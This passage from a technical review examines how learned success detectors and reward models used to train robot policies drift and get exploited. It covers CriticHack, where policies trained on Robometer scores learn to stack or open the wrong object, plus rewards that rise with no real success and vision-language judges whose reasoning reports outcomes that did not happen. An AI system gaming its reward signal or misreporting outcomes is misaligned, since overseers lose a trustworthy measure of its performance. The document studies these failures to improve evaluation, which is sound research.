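On the stacking task, the robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position. When the two cubes swapped places, it largely switched which one it stacked. A stack of the decoy therefore replaces a stack of the target, and what matters is which of the two scores higher.

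When the decoy cube was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second position, whichever cube stood there. *CriticHack* therefore predicted before training that wrong-object stacks would increase if the decoy stood in the second position, but not if the target did. With the decoy in that position, training on Robometer's scores raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on the simulator's signal eliminated them. With the cubes swapped, Robometer training also eliminated them, and task success reached 88%. Training on near-red and blue decoys together also ended with no wrong-object stacks, as predicted.

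I find it hard to describe this as a detector that is simply good or bad at the task.

The same scoring quirk ruined the policy in one layout and helped it in another. In a fleet, a single frozen detector's calibration could likewise drift badly at one table but not at the next.

### When true success falls

In the drawer runs so far, successes and wrong-object failures both increased, replacing attempts that had achieved nothing. On the second drawer layout, 302 such attempts became successes after Robometer training and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

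This eventually stops because the low-scoring failures run out. With the constant scores of the worked example, the average reward reaches 0.61 at a strength of about 8.8, when wrong-object failures make up 37% of attempts. After that, they would slowly give way to successes, which score 0.64. Real scores vary within each class, however, and strong training favours whichever outcome has the highest scores. On the second layout, the wrong drawer accounted for 13 of the 16 top-scoring attempts out of nearly 21,000.

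*CriticHack* reached this second regime by freezing the policy network and training only a small selector, which picked one of 24 fixed noise inputs for the network. The selector could settle on the few inputs that scored best. In two runs with one algorithm, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and from 14 to 53, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. Robometer's mean score more than doubled in both runs. Across 20 selector runs on both tasks, with Robometer and an older image-and-text model called LIV, wrong-object failures increased in 11, but in none of the six drawer runs with LIV.

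Other robot studies report rising scores without any real learning. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained to assemble a nut using a general vision-language model's rewards collected increasing reward but never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that this was the main way general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed as rewards. Anyone who checks the true success rate can easily spot these failures, but in the first regime the same check is reassuring.

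### Taking away the reward for the wrong object

If wrong-object failures grow because of their scores, lowering those scores should stop the growth. *CriticHack* lowered them by editing the frames given to Robometer. After each attempt, it restored the simulator state for each of the eight frames, moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, and rendered the frames again. When the arm had pulled the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the edited frames showed the middle drawer closed and the upper drawer in its starting position. The mean score of wrong-object failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while successes stayed at about 0.61.

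Training on this re-rendered reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's own signal. In the stacking layout that had gone wrong, it eliminated wrong-object stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

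A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. It failed on the drawers because nearly all successful attempts nudged another drawer by at least that much. Training on the rule cut successes from 88 to 25 of 512.

The repair needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can put the objects back where they were. A fleet learning from real video has no simulator state to restore. The same scores can still serve as a warning before training if a person labels a first batch of rollouts.

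### Filtering and imitation

Many fleets filter rollouts and imitate the accepted ones instead of running reinforcement learning against a score. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) describes a small version of this for the VLA *π*0.5, which is to run the policy 30 times on a task and fine-tune it on the successes.

Filtering also reweights the policy's rollouts, with the chance of acceptance in place of the exponential. If the detector accepts a share *a*(*c*) of outcome *c*, and the next policy copies the accepted rollouts perfectly, then

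$$p_{1}(c) = \frac{p_0(c)\,a(c)}{\sum_{c'} p_0(c')\,a(c')}$$

The denominator is the reported success rate, so an outcome becomes more common when the detector accepts it more often than it accepts rollouts overall. The next policy's true success rate equals the detector's precision in the current round.

On the drawer figures, filtering is harsher than the tilt. One round with the 0.6 test would raise true success from 17% to 48% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 48%, leaving almost no other failures. Because the detector accepts wrong-object failures at a higher rate than true successes, a second round would lower true success to 45%. No real policy copies its data so exactly, and fleets often mix in demonstrations and older rollouts, which would weaken the effect.

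*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the inequality *u* ≥ 1 + log *u* to prove that imitating filtered successes maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. But the proof assumes the filter is correct. With a learned detector, the bound applies to the reported success rate, which also counts failures the detector accepted as successes.

Filtering has some advantages over reinforcement learning. A threshold treats all accepted rollouts alike, so a wrong-object failure that scores 0.99 gets no more weight than a success that scores 0.7. Reinforcement learning collects new attempts after every update, 40 times per run in *CriticHack*, and each batch is another chance to find a failure that the detector accepts. Filtering selects only once per round, from what the policy already does. Dropping the negative examples also makes training stable, according to *Tapered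 Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025). However, a policy that only imitates never learns to avoid the failures that the detector catches.

To prepare the policy for its second drawer layout, *CriticHack* trained it on recorded attempts weighted by their Robometer scores. This is close to a soft filter, although the paper did not test filtering itself. Wrong-object failures rose from 1 to 7 of 32 attempts. This is a single small test, but it suggests that imitation can amplify a detector's mistakes too.

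## How large is the measured drift, and do general-purpose detectors avoid it?

The clearest before-and-after measurement of drift comes from Qi and colleagues, who reused one round's failure detectors on the next round's policy. The share of failures that the detectors identified correctly fell by 22 to 43 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. These detectors were small programs that read a simulator's internal state to name the type of failure, so the figures do not apply directly to a success detector that works from camera images.

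Camera-based detectors have drifted too, including Zhang and colleagues' frozen reward model and Guan and colleagues' fixed judge. Most other evidence on large pretrained detectors comes from testing them once, which can reveal a weakness but not whether it is growing.

### Old detectors, new failures

Qi and colleagues ran two rounds on three simulated benchmarks: six long household tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, 50 tabletop tasks for two-armed robots from RoboTwin, and ten kitchen tasks from RoboCasa. In each round, an AI agent read a sample of the failed rollouts and grouped them into failure modes. Failures in the same mode stall at the same step in the same way, for example with the robot standing at a closed drawer with both hands full.

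For each failure mode, the agent wrote a program that steps through a recorded rollout and marks where the failure begins. The program uses the positions of the robot and objects, and facts such as whether the gripper holds the jar. These programs ran on all the failed rollouts. The agent also wrote recovery programs, which restarted the simulation from the marked state and tried to complete the failed step. The successful recoveries became training data for the next policy.

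After the first retraining, the researchers ran the old programs on the new policy's failures. The agent then revised the programs, and the researchers ran the revised versions on the same failures. The table gives the share of failed rollouts that the programs attributed to the correct failure mode.

| Benchmark | Original programs, starting policy | Original programs, retrained policy | Revised programs, retrained policy |
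|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 97% | 54% | 96% |
| RoboTwin | 94% | 60% | 93% |
| RoboCasa | 94% | 72% | 94% |

These drops are too large to be due to chance. Judging by the policies' success rates, the middle column is based on roughly 200 failures each for BEHAVIOR-1K and RoboCasa, and about 1,000 for RoboTwin.

The recovery programs degraded even faster. The share of failure states that the system both detected and recovered from fell from 85% to 27% on BEHAVIOR-1K, from 94% to 33% on RoboTwin and from 67% to 47% on RoboCasa. Revision raised these figures to 78%, 83% and 71%.

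The policy's success rate was a poor predictor of this drift. The biggest drop in detection came on BEHAVIOR-1K, where success had risen by only six points, from 23% to 29%. One of its tasks, canning meat, shows how failures can change while the success rate doesn't. The robot has to open a cabinet, take out a jar, open the lid, fetch a sausage and put it in the jar. No version of the policy ever succeeded. But after one round, the share of attempts that never got the jar out of the cabinet fell from 51% to 12%, while the share that got it out and then failed to open the lid rose from 24% to 40%. After the second round, 79% of attempts got as far as the sausage, so a detector written for fumbled jars had little left to detect.

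### How much of the drop would matter to a success detector?

A success detector's task is easier in one respect, because it only has to detect that the jar has no sausage in it, not identify what went wrong. Other figures from Qi and colleagues suggest that some of the drop came from misnaming failures, which would not affect such a detector. On separate test episodes, they counted the failed episodes in which no program found an unresolved failure of a known type. On RoboTwin, these made up 10% of the starting policy's failed episodes and 40% of the retrained policy's. The share rose only from 18% to 24% on BEHAVIOR-1K and fell slightly, from 14% to 12%, on RoboCasa.

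On those two benchmarks, the old programs probably still detected most failed rollouts but often mislabeled the failure mode. Mislabeling is a serious problem for a system that chooses a different recovery for each failure mode, but harmless if the system only discards failures.

The programs also ran only on rollouts that had already failed, so the test does not measure precision, true-positive rate or false-positive rate as those terms are used for success detectors. But the programs read exact positions from the simulator, so shadows, blocked views and camera angles could not have caused the drop. It came from the change in the policy's failures, so the test is unusually direct evidence that such changes cause drift.

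Some of the measured change may still come from the test setup. On BEHAVIOR-1K, the agent wrote its programs after reading 20 failures per task, about half of those available, and the first column includes those failures. A cleaner comparison would also have run the original programs on fresh failures from the starting policy. The revised programs had a similar advantage, since the agent revised them using some of the rollouts in the last column. Qi and colleagues also do not state who or what labeled the correct failure modes. If the agent did, the figures near 95% partly measure how well its programs match its own labels. None of this seems enough to produce a 43-point drop, but the comparison covers only one change of policy.

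### Large pretrained detectors during training

A detector programmed to recognize five kinds of failure will miss a sixth. A large pretrained model like Robometer is trained on a great many kinds of failure and doesn't need each one specified. It may still need updating, even though this broad training can make it seem finished.

Liang and colleagues trained a policy on a real robot to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on the table, once with RoboReward supplying the rewards and ending the episodes, and once with Robometer. Both detectors stayed frozen. In about 40 minutes of training, RoboReward flagged 51 successes, of which only 6 were real, a precision of 12%. Many of the 45 false positives involved the wrong object. Robometer flagged 18 successes, all real, although with so few cases its true precision could be as low as about 82%.

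These are totals for whole runs, so they do not show whether either detector got worse as the policy changed. The two policies also produced different rollouts for the detectors to judge. Without a count of the failures each detector correctly rejected, the false-positive rates cannot be calculated.

In a longer task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. The starting policy already tended to drop the corn beside the pot, and RoboReward often scored that as a success, which let the policy move on to the lid. After training with RoboReward, the policy often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate was still 20%, compared with 70% with Robometer. RoboReward had this weakness before training began. Training may have made the mistake more common, but Liang and colleagues did not measure how often RoboReward scored it as a success early and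 late in the run.

Robometer's clean record with the bowl did not extend to the drawers in *CriticHack*. Liang and colleagues themselves found errors when they tested it on 100 recordings of seven tasks that were new to it, such as moving a banana and folding a towel. The next table gives the shares of failures and successes that each detector accepted, calculated from their results and averaged over the tasks. It includes VLAC, another pretrained reward model.

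| Detector | Failures accepted | Successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 80% | 100% |
| RoboReward-4B | 31% | 63% |
| Robometer | 23% | 70% |
| VLAC | 5% | 10% |

All four detectors are general-purpose, but they err in opposite directions. GPT-5 mini accepted nearly everything and VLAC almost nothing. Robometer's false-positive rate also varied a lot by task. It accepted none of the failures at moving a banana but 46% of the failures at folding a towel. These figures are rough because each task had only about a dozen failures. Still, a fleet's false-positive rate could jump without any retraining if its work changed from moving fruit to folding laundry.

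### A rising reward with no successes

The nut-assembly experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* comes closer to measuring drift in a general-purpose detector. The reward rose during training even though the policy never succeeded. In the paper's main experiments, a frozen vision-language model labeled each episode a success or failure once, at the end. If it did the same here, the average reward is the false-positive rate, because every episode labeled a success was a failure, and the rising curve shows a frozen detector's false-positive rate growing as the policy trained. The curve averages five runs of continuous reinforcement learning, so it does not show how much the rate would change from one fleet deployment to the next.

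The model tended to declare success too early, for example when the robot had only picked the object up. The researchers tried to fix this without retraining the model, by rewriting its instruction. A second vision-language model looked at examples of wrong verdicts and proposed a new wording, which replaced the old one if it scored better on a few human or scripted demonstrations. The score was

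$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips correctly rejected and TPR is the true-positive rate. The weight of 0.01 means that removing one percentage point of false positives is worth as much as recognising every success. An instruction that rejects everything therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The search sometimes got stuck on such instructions, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

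When the task was to pick up a can and put it in a bin, the new instruction cut the false-positive rate from 26.1% to 0%, but it also cut the true-positive rate from 100% to 68.8%. Policies still learned better with the new instruction, on both simulated and real robots. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 episodes was 20 percentage points higher than with the original instruction.

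But the 0% is only weak evidence against drift. The researchers made the clips by cutting successful demonstrations short, so the only "failures" were good attempts that had not finished yet, and the clips would not include a can dropped beside the bin. They also measured both error rates on the same clips they had used to choose the instruction, and they fixed the instruction before the policy began to train. The researchers warn that the new wording could overfit if the visual conditions change. A policy that starts to fail in a new way poses a similar risk.

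### Contact is hard to see

FailBench, a benchmark by Navasardyan and colleagues, shows where general-purpose detectors are weakest. It contains 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, and three quarters of the failures happened naturally. It tests each detector once on finished recordings, so the results below don't show whether detectors drift with retraining.

The strongest detectors did well when they could judge the outcome from which object had moved and where, but badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a gripper had closed on an object or a peg had gone all the way in. Gemini 3 Flash, the best detector overall, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 on one source of real tabletop attempts, compared with 0.60 on assembly.

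The tendency to predict success when the evidence is ambiguous may be part of the reason. The researchers noticed it in some of the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it, the best detector with visible reasoning. In one case, the reasoning left unresolved whether a toy was inside a drawer or only at its mouth. In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the reasoning described seeing the apple in the bowl. The model also counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway.

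This was an informal reading of a small share of one model's errors, and Navasardyan and colleagues say it is not a statistical result. The bias towards success is not universal, since two of their 13 detectors answered "failure" to almost everything. They did measure the length of the reasoning, however, and Gemma's averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones. Getting the model to think for longer is therefore unlikely to help much.

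Combining detectors did not solve the problem either. A majority vote among the best three scored 0.78 overall, while the best one alone scored 0.76 in the same comparison. On assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. Cropping the video to the part of the scene that decides the outcome worked slightly better, raising Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. On assembly, the score rose only from 0.567 to 0.591.

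Newer models may do better. The panel included neither the latest general models nor Google's specialised robot models. They would still face the same difficulty, because the evidence often takes up a few dozen pixels and sometimes does not appear in the image at all.

### Why fine-tuning hurts in one study

A general detector that is weak on a fleet's tasks can be fine-tuned on robot failures. Navasardyan and colleagues compared five detectors that other groups had fine-tuned this way with the general models those groups had started from. They gave both models in each pair the same prompt and inputs, and scored each model by its average balanced accuracy over 13 of the 14 sources.

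| Fine-tuned detector | After fine-tuning | Before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

None of the five fine-tuned detectors outperformed its starting model overall. Guardian and FailSense practically tied with theirs, and the other three were clearly worse. Guardian beat its starting model on the two sources its own developers had created, but on the other eleven it scored 0.596, compared with 0.639 for the starting model.

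RoboFAC-7B did badly even at home. On a balanced sample from the RoboFAC dataset, which its developers had built, it correctly labelled all 30 failures but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its developers had reported an accuracy of 80.6%, on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. Navasardyan and colleagues showed that the two results agree. With 960 failures and 244 successes, a detector that catches every failure and recognises 6.7% of successes has an accuracy of

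$$\frac{960 + 0.067 \times 244}{1204} \approx 81\%$$

A detector like this would appear highly accurate in a fleet's first round if the policy mostly failed. Once the policy succeeded 90% of the time, the detector's accuracy would be about 16%, even with the same error rates.

### Why it helps in another

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, found large gains from fine-tuning. They tested Robometer on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and MetaWorld, before and after fine-tuning it on each. Their measure was Kendall's tau, which takes pairs of rollouts and subtracts the share that the detector ranks the wrong way round from the share that it ranks correctly. Some detectors in their tables score a perfect 1.00, so the measure evidently counts only pairs with one success and one failure. In that case, it is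 AUROC on a different scale:

$$\tau = 2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1$$

Fine-tuning raised Robometer's tau from 0.03 to 0.85 on LIBERO and from 0.47 to 0.65 on MetaWorld. The LIBERO gain is like AUROC rising from 0.52, which is close to guessing, to 0.93.

The two studies got opposite results mainly because they used different test sets. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned and tested within one benchmark at a time, so the robot, scenes and tasks stayed the same. This matches Guardian's advantage in the setting it was trained on. Navasardyan and colleagues mostly tested detectors on robots, cameras and tasks that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

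The training data also differed. For each benchmark, Wu and colleagues used a fairly even mix of 400 successful demonstrations and 452 failures, which they made by adding random disturbances to the robot's actions in other demonstrations. The RoboFAC dataset has 9,440 failures and only 1,282 successes, so a detector trained to answer yes or no on such data can score well by nearly always answering no. Robometer learns partly by comparing two recordings and picking the better one, which makes it less likely to favour one answer. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on RoboFAC and tested it there, its tau rose from 0.44 to 0.80, whereas another detector answered "failure" almost every time with the same dataset.

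Part of that contrast comes from the choice of measure. Kendall's tau, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores, while balanced accuracy depends on the yes-or-no labels and therefore on the threshold. On LIBERO, fine-tuning also brought Robometer's scores closer to the yes-or-no outcomes, reducing their mean squared error from 0.21 to 0.10. A constant score of 0.5 would give 0.25. Wu and colleagues do not report true-positive and false-positive rates at a fixed threshold in these tables, so the gain in label quality is unclear.

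The size of the gain on LIBERO also calls for some caution, because the starting point is strangely low for a model whose original training data included LIBERO. Liang and colleagues measured how steadily Robometer's scores rise during successful attempts and found a correlation with time of 0.96 on one set of LIBERO tasks and 0.93 on MetaWorld. Wu and colleagues used the same kind of measure and found −0.01 on other LIBERO tasks and 0.00 on MetaWorld. This gap suggests that the two groups prepared the videos differently, so some of the improvement may come from adapting the model to a new input format rather than teaching it to recognise failures. That sensitivity to format would still be a reason for users to check a pretrained detector on their own cameras before relying on it.

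### Tests on the next policy are missing

eVTA0 scored highest in the comparison, with a tau of 0.98 on LIBERO and 0.94 on MetaWorld. Wu and colleagues trained this reward model on 1,600 rollouts per benchmark, with similar numbers of successes and failures. The test rollouts came from the same policy as the training rollouts, which is about the most favourable test a detector can get. It corresponds to the first column of the table from Qi and colleagues, where the original programs identified at least 94% of failures. The eVTA0 scores are for one frozen version tested on one policy. Wu and colleagues updated the model as the policy changed in a separate experiment.

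Robometer's fine-tuning was a slightly harder test. The detector was trained on artificial failures and still ranked a real policy's failures well, so a detector can recognise many of a policy's mistakes without having been trained on them. In a fleet, it would also have to recognise the next policy's failures, after training has removed the ones it catches most easily. Wu and colleagues could have measured this by saving the fine-tuned detector, training a policy on its rewards and comparing the detector's scores for the new rollouts with the simulator's record of success. Their reward-quality tables do not include this comparison.

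## What did multi-round robot learning studies do about their detectors?

Qi and colleagues re-tested their failure detectors after retraining the policy. None of the best-known multi-round studies reports doing the same for whatever labelled its successes. In two of the recent fleet projects, people labelled the successes, so there was no learned success detector to drift.

Two other studies relied on a learned detector with real robots, and both kept it frozen. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) used a network that predicts how many steps remain in a task. SOAR, a 2024 system for autonomous practice, used a vision-language model. In the table, "not reported" means that the main paper does not include this information.

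| Study | Who or what labelled success | Rounds | Labeller updated? | Accuracy measured again? | Policy's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | Human annotators | 2 | No model to update | Not reported | Above 90% on T-shirts; about 90% at folding and labelling boxes |
| Wang and colleagues | Not reported for the fleet's attempts | Continuous, 4 hours | Not reported | Not reported | Average score from 0.76 to 0.95 |
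| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Operators | Continuous, one day with 96 robots | No model to update | Not reported | 79.2% to 98.3% on phone packaging |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues | Frozen steps-to-go network | Continuous, about 20 hours | No | Not reported | 62–63% to 87–88% on real block pushing |
| *F4R* | A success checker for each task | 3 | Not reported | Not reported | 30%, 80%, 90%, 95% on stacking bowls |
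| SOAR | Frozen vision-language model | 1 | No | No second round to measure | 28% to 57% |

### When people supply the labels

Amin and colleagues trained *π*0.6* with a method called RECAP. Annotators follow criteria written for each task, such as how neatly the robot folded a shirt. For T-shirts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, with no human corrections. The first round raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robots faster. For cardboard boxes, each round had 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human interventions, and success rose in both rounds.

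The learned evaluator in RECAP is the value function, a network that estimates how far the robot is from finishing. Each round retrains this network and the policy from their own pretrained checkpoints, using all the data collected so far for the task. Amin and colleagues attribute this choice to practical experience and report no comparison with continuing from the previous round's networks.

People label each new batch, so the value function learns from human-labeled failures of the latest policy. That should protect it from much of the drift described so far, as long as each batch contains enough failures. Its accuracy is unclear because Amin and colleagues report no error rate for either round. They illustrate the value function with plots of individual attempts, including a successful fold and a tipped-over water filter.

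People can also apply a new definition of success immediately. In one experiment, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy met this standard 97% of the time. A detector trained to accept any neatly folded shirt would probably have needed new examples before it could apply the rule.

The 96-robot run in *Learning from Fleet Experience* illustrates how much work human labelling takes at scale. The run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour's break for lunch, and produced 9,834 attempts. Outside the break, the fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute, so the operators had to supply a label every 2.5 seconds on average. They also reset the scenes. An attempt could enter training only after someone had labelled it.

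This method uses a learned image encoder, and no value function, to match the end of a failed attempt with similar moments in successful ones. The researchers froze the encoder at the start so that old and new recordings would stay comparable. If the encoder matches badly, training gives extra weight to the wrong successes. The encoder cannot mislabel a failure as a success, so its mistakes are less dangerous than a success detector's.

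Even with human labels, the policy did not always improve. After training with only eight robots, it was worse than the starting policy at assembling a stool and packaging a phone. With 16 robots, success at packaging a phone rose from 79.2% to 86.7%. When the researchers switched off the matching and sampled all successes equally, success fell to 64.2%. Operators labelled the attempts in both runs, so the difference came from how training used the labelled data, and a fleet that gets worse after retraining does not necessarily have a faulty detector.

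Human labels also contain errors, and neither study reports how often two people disagreed about the same attempt. People can mark a failure late, so the fleet method leaves out the last third of a second of each failed attempt when it looks for similar successes.

### A value function that keeps learning

Wang and colleagues updated the policy continuously instead of in separate rounds. Their 16 robots collected about 60 robot-hours of experience in four hours, and the central computer sent them a new policy every 50 training steps. Two other networks also kept learning throughout. The critic scores possible actions, and the other network predicts the range of scores the recorded actions would receive in a given situation.

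Both networks depend on success labels. Before the fleet started, the researchers trained them on 652.5 hours of recordings, most of which could be labelled without judging the outcome. Human demonstrations counted as successes, and recordings of people deliberately exploring failures counted as failures. Only the 128 hours of attempts by earlier policies had mixed outcomes. The training algorithm also uses a success signal for the fleet's own attempts, but the paper does not say who or what provides it. Operators were watching the robots and could take over, so they may well have supplied it.

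Continuous updates would not correct wrong labels. If a detector counted overhanging cups as successes, the critic would learn to rate the actions leading to them highly, and more training would reinforce those ratings.

The method also becomes more optimistic as its predictions become more certain. It trains the critic towards a high quantile of the predicted scores, and chooses that quantile by

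$$\tau = 0.9 - 0.3H$$

within fixed limits. *H* measures how spread out the predictions are, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for none. If *H* fell from 0.6 to 0.2, for example, the quantile would rise from 0.72 to 0.84. Wang and colleagues found that *H* did fall during training, and they interpret this as growing confidence. But a network trained on consistently wrong labels could become just as confident. To show that its confidence was justified, they would have to compare its predictions with audited outcomes from the latest policy. They show example curves for one successful and one failed attempt at making tea, which is too few to measure calibration.

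The 95% average can't serve as the base rate in the precision formula because it combines two kinds of score. On the four grocery tasks, each attempt either succeeded or failed, and the average was about 99%. On the four longer tasks, trained evaluators gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0, and the average was 91%. A robot that completed seven of eight steps and failed the last would score 0.875, though a strict success detector would classify the attempt as a failure.

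Training on the earlier recordings had already raised the average from 0.76 to 0.88. The four hours of fleet learning, when detector drift could have mattered, added only the last seven points.

### Practising against a frozen detector

Ghasemipour and colleagues left the judging to a model. They first fine-tuned a vision-language model on human demonstrations, both to choose actions and to predict how many time steps remain before the robot reaches a goal. If *d*(*o*, *g*) is the predicted number of steps from observation *o* to goal *g*, the reward for each step of practice is

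$$r_t = d(o_t,g) - d(o_{t+1},g)$$

The robot earns a positive reward when it seems to have moved closer to the goal. On real robots, the attempt ends as a success when the prediction falls to a very small number of steps, *s*:

$$\text{success}(o,g) = 1 \quad \text{if } d(o,g) \le s$$

The same prediction determines both the reward and the success label, so if the detector mistook an overhanging cup for a finished placement, the robot would receive the reward and the attempt would end.

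The policy is the only one of the title's "self-improving" models that improves. Both it and the predictor start from checkpoints saved before practice, and the predictor stays frozen from then on.

On real robots that push coloured blocks around a table, this raised success from 62–63% to 87–88% in runs of about 20 hours, which added only about 3% to the number of attempts at this kind of task. One person looked after three or four robots and reset a station when a block fell off. This is good evidence that a frozen detector can support a large improvement. But the main text gives no true-positive or false-positive rate for the detector and does not identify who or what scored the final tests. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe the detector as much more reliable than a yes-or-no classifier trained on the same data, but they give no figures for that comparison either.

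The robots then practised pushing a toy banana instead of blocks. They started with the policy from the block practice, and the same frozen predictor still detected success, though it had never been trained on bananas. In about eight hours with two robots, success rose from about 63% to 85%. No other study here comes closer to testing a frozen detector on a later policy. But without error counts, it is impossible to tell how much the detector's accuracy changed, or whether the banana or the new policy caused any change.

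The task probably helped, because it is easy to tell from camera images whether one block has reached another, and detectors in FailBench were most accurate on outcomes of this kind. The reward may have helped too. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that it favours situations from which the human demonstrators would finish quickly, which tends to keep the policy near situations familiar to the predictor. This protection works only while the predictions are right. If an unfamiliar failure looked almost finished, the reward would draw the policy towards it just as strongly.

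Contact was harder to judge. In a simulated task, a two-armed robot had to push a peg to the end of a socket. The cameras could not see the end of the socket, so the researchers added a bonus to the reward whenever the simulator recorded a full insertion. A real fleet would need a sensor or a person to confirm that the peg was fully inserted.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that practising beyond the best point can lower the success rate. They suspect that the policy over-optimises the reward, but they do not separate this from other causes. Over-optimisation would fit the results of Zhang and colleagues with their frozen reward model. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest collecting and labelling robot attempts to train the predictor, because it has difficulty recognising failures outside the demonstrations.

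SOAR also used a frozen detector, but it is weaker evidence about drift because its main result, a rise in the policy's success rate from 28% to 57%, comes from a single improvement step. In that step, the detector, a vision-language model, labelled only the starting policy's attempts, so the result doesn't show whether it could still judge the improved policy's attempts.

RoboCat (2023), an older system, used a different kind of label. As Ghasemipour and colleagues describe it, RoboCat ran its policy, relabelled each attempt with the goal the robot had actually reached, and added it to the data for imitation. If the robot left a cup hanging over the edge, the attempt would become a correct example of that placement. These labels don't depend on whether the robot did what it was told, so a false positive cannot enter the training data in the usual way. But the robot may collect many good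 examples of reaching unwanted goals, and Ghasemipour and colleagues warn that this form of learning can fail. Someone still has to judge success to find out whether the policy is improving at the intended task.

### Moving the judgement into a simulator

*F4R* uses a success checker on real attempts but does most of its retraining in simulation. The checker separates successes from failures, and an agent built on GPT-5.5 diagnoses each failure. The system then rebuilds the scene in a simulator, varies the details that seem to have caused the failure, and trains the policy there. It keeps the generated demonstrations that pass the simulator's own success test, and it also runs reinforcement learning in these rebuilt scenes. The policy therefore never gets its reward directly from a camera-based detector, which removes the main way that training amplifies a detector's mistakes.

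The real-world checker still determines which failures the policy practises on. If it accepts an overhanging cup, nobody rebuilds that failure. The system generates new demonstrations from successful real attempts, so it could even use this attempt as a model. The simulator should reject copies that leave the cup hanging if its success test is strict enough.

The system has a partial safeguard against the opposite mistake, marking a success as a failure. The agent receives only attempts already marked as failures, and its output format has the answer "no" for success filled in. If the robot had succeeded, the agent would have to look for a cause that did not exist. Before training, however, the system runs the original policy in the rebuilt scene. If the policy succeeds more than 70% of the time, the system discards the diagnosis and tries again. After three rejections, it stops targeting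 that failure and varies the scene broadly instead. The system has no similar check for failures that the real-world checker missed.

The researchers measured the agent's accuracy but not the checker's. On 80 failed attempts from eight tasks, the agent correctly identified both the stage and the cause in 69 cases, and in another five on a second try. Slight camera shifts accounted for four of the remaining errors and lighting changes for two. Because the test included only failed attempts, it gives no false-positive rate. The paper reports only one overall result, not one for each cycle of retraining.

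Success at stacking bowls rose from 30% to 80%, 90% and then 95% over three cycles. Success at picking fruit rose from 40% to 100% after one cycle and stayed there. Each of these tests had 20 attempts, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 84%. The cup task mentioned earlier fell from 60% to 50% before reaching 90%. If it also had 20 attempts per test, that fall was a difference of only two successes, which is too small to attribute to the detector or any other cause.

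### Why autonomous data helped less in an earlier study

*So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* reported much less encouraging results. Across seven simulated and real tasks, data that robots collected by themselves improved policies only modestly, and collecting more human demonstrations often helped considerably more. The 15% error of its sock-folding classifier, mentioned earlier, is a validation error measured on held-out examples collected before the detector was deployed, so the error could have been higher under later policies.

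The later results do not simply overturn this. The 2024 paper argued that detecting success and resetting the scene take too much work to scale up, and people did both in the 96-robot project. The project does show that robots' own attempts can be excellent training data once someone has labelled them. Average success on its five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3% without further demonstrations or corrections.

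Ghasemipour and colleagues reply more directly, because they also automated the labels. In simulated block pushing, 10% more robot time spent on practice raised success from 45% to 75%, while eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. But the robots could get success signals from the simulator, so this comparison tests the learned reward more than the learned success detector. The real-robot runs tested both, but on a task where success is far easier to see than in sock folding, so the two papers could both be right about the tasks they chose.

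### What rising success reveals about a detector

If people or a simulator score the final attempts, a rising success rate is evidence that the policy has improved, but much weaker evidence about the detector that supplied the training labels. A policy can improve greatly even when the detector accepts many failures. In the earlier filtering example, a detector that accepted 90% of successes and 20% of failures still raised the policy's success rate from 60% to 87% in one round. The gain in real block pushing was similar, though it came from reinforcement learning rather than filtering, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

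The same rise would result if the detector accepted 45% of successes and 10% of failures, because only the ratio of the two rates matters in this calculation. This second detector would discard more than half of the successes. An engineer could not tell from the policy's success rate which of the two detectors was in use.

The success rate also lags behind changes in the detector's reliability. The rate after a round reflects labels on attempts by earlier policies, whereas the next round depends on how well the detector can judge the new policy. A fleet could therefore reach its highest success rate just as its detector became unreliable. A plateau in the success rate would not show whether the detector is reliable either. The T-shirt policy levelled off above 90% with human labels, presumably because there was little left to improve, but a policy trained on a detector's persistent mistakes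 can also level off.

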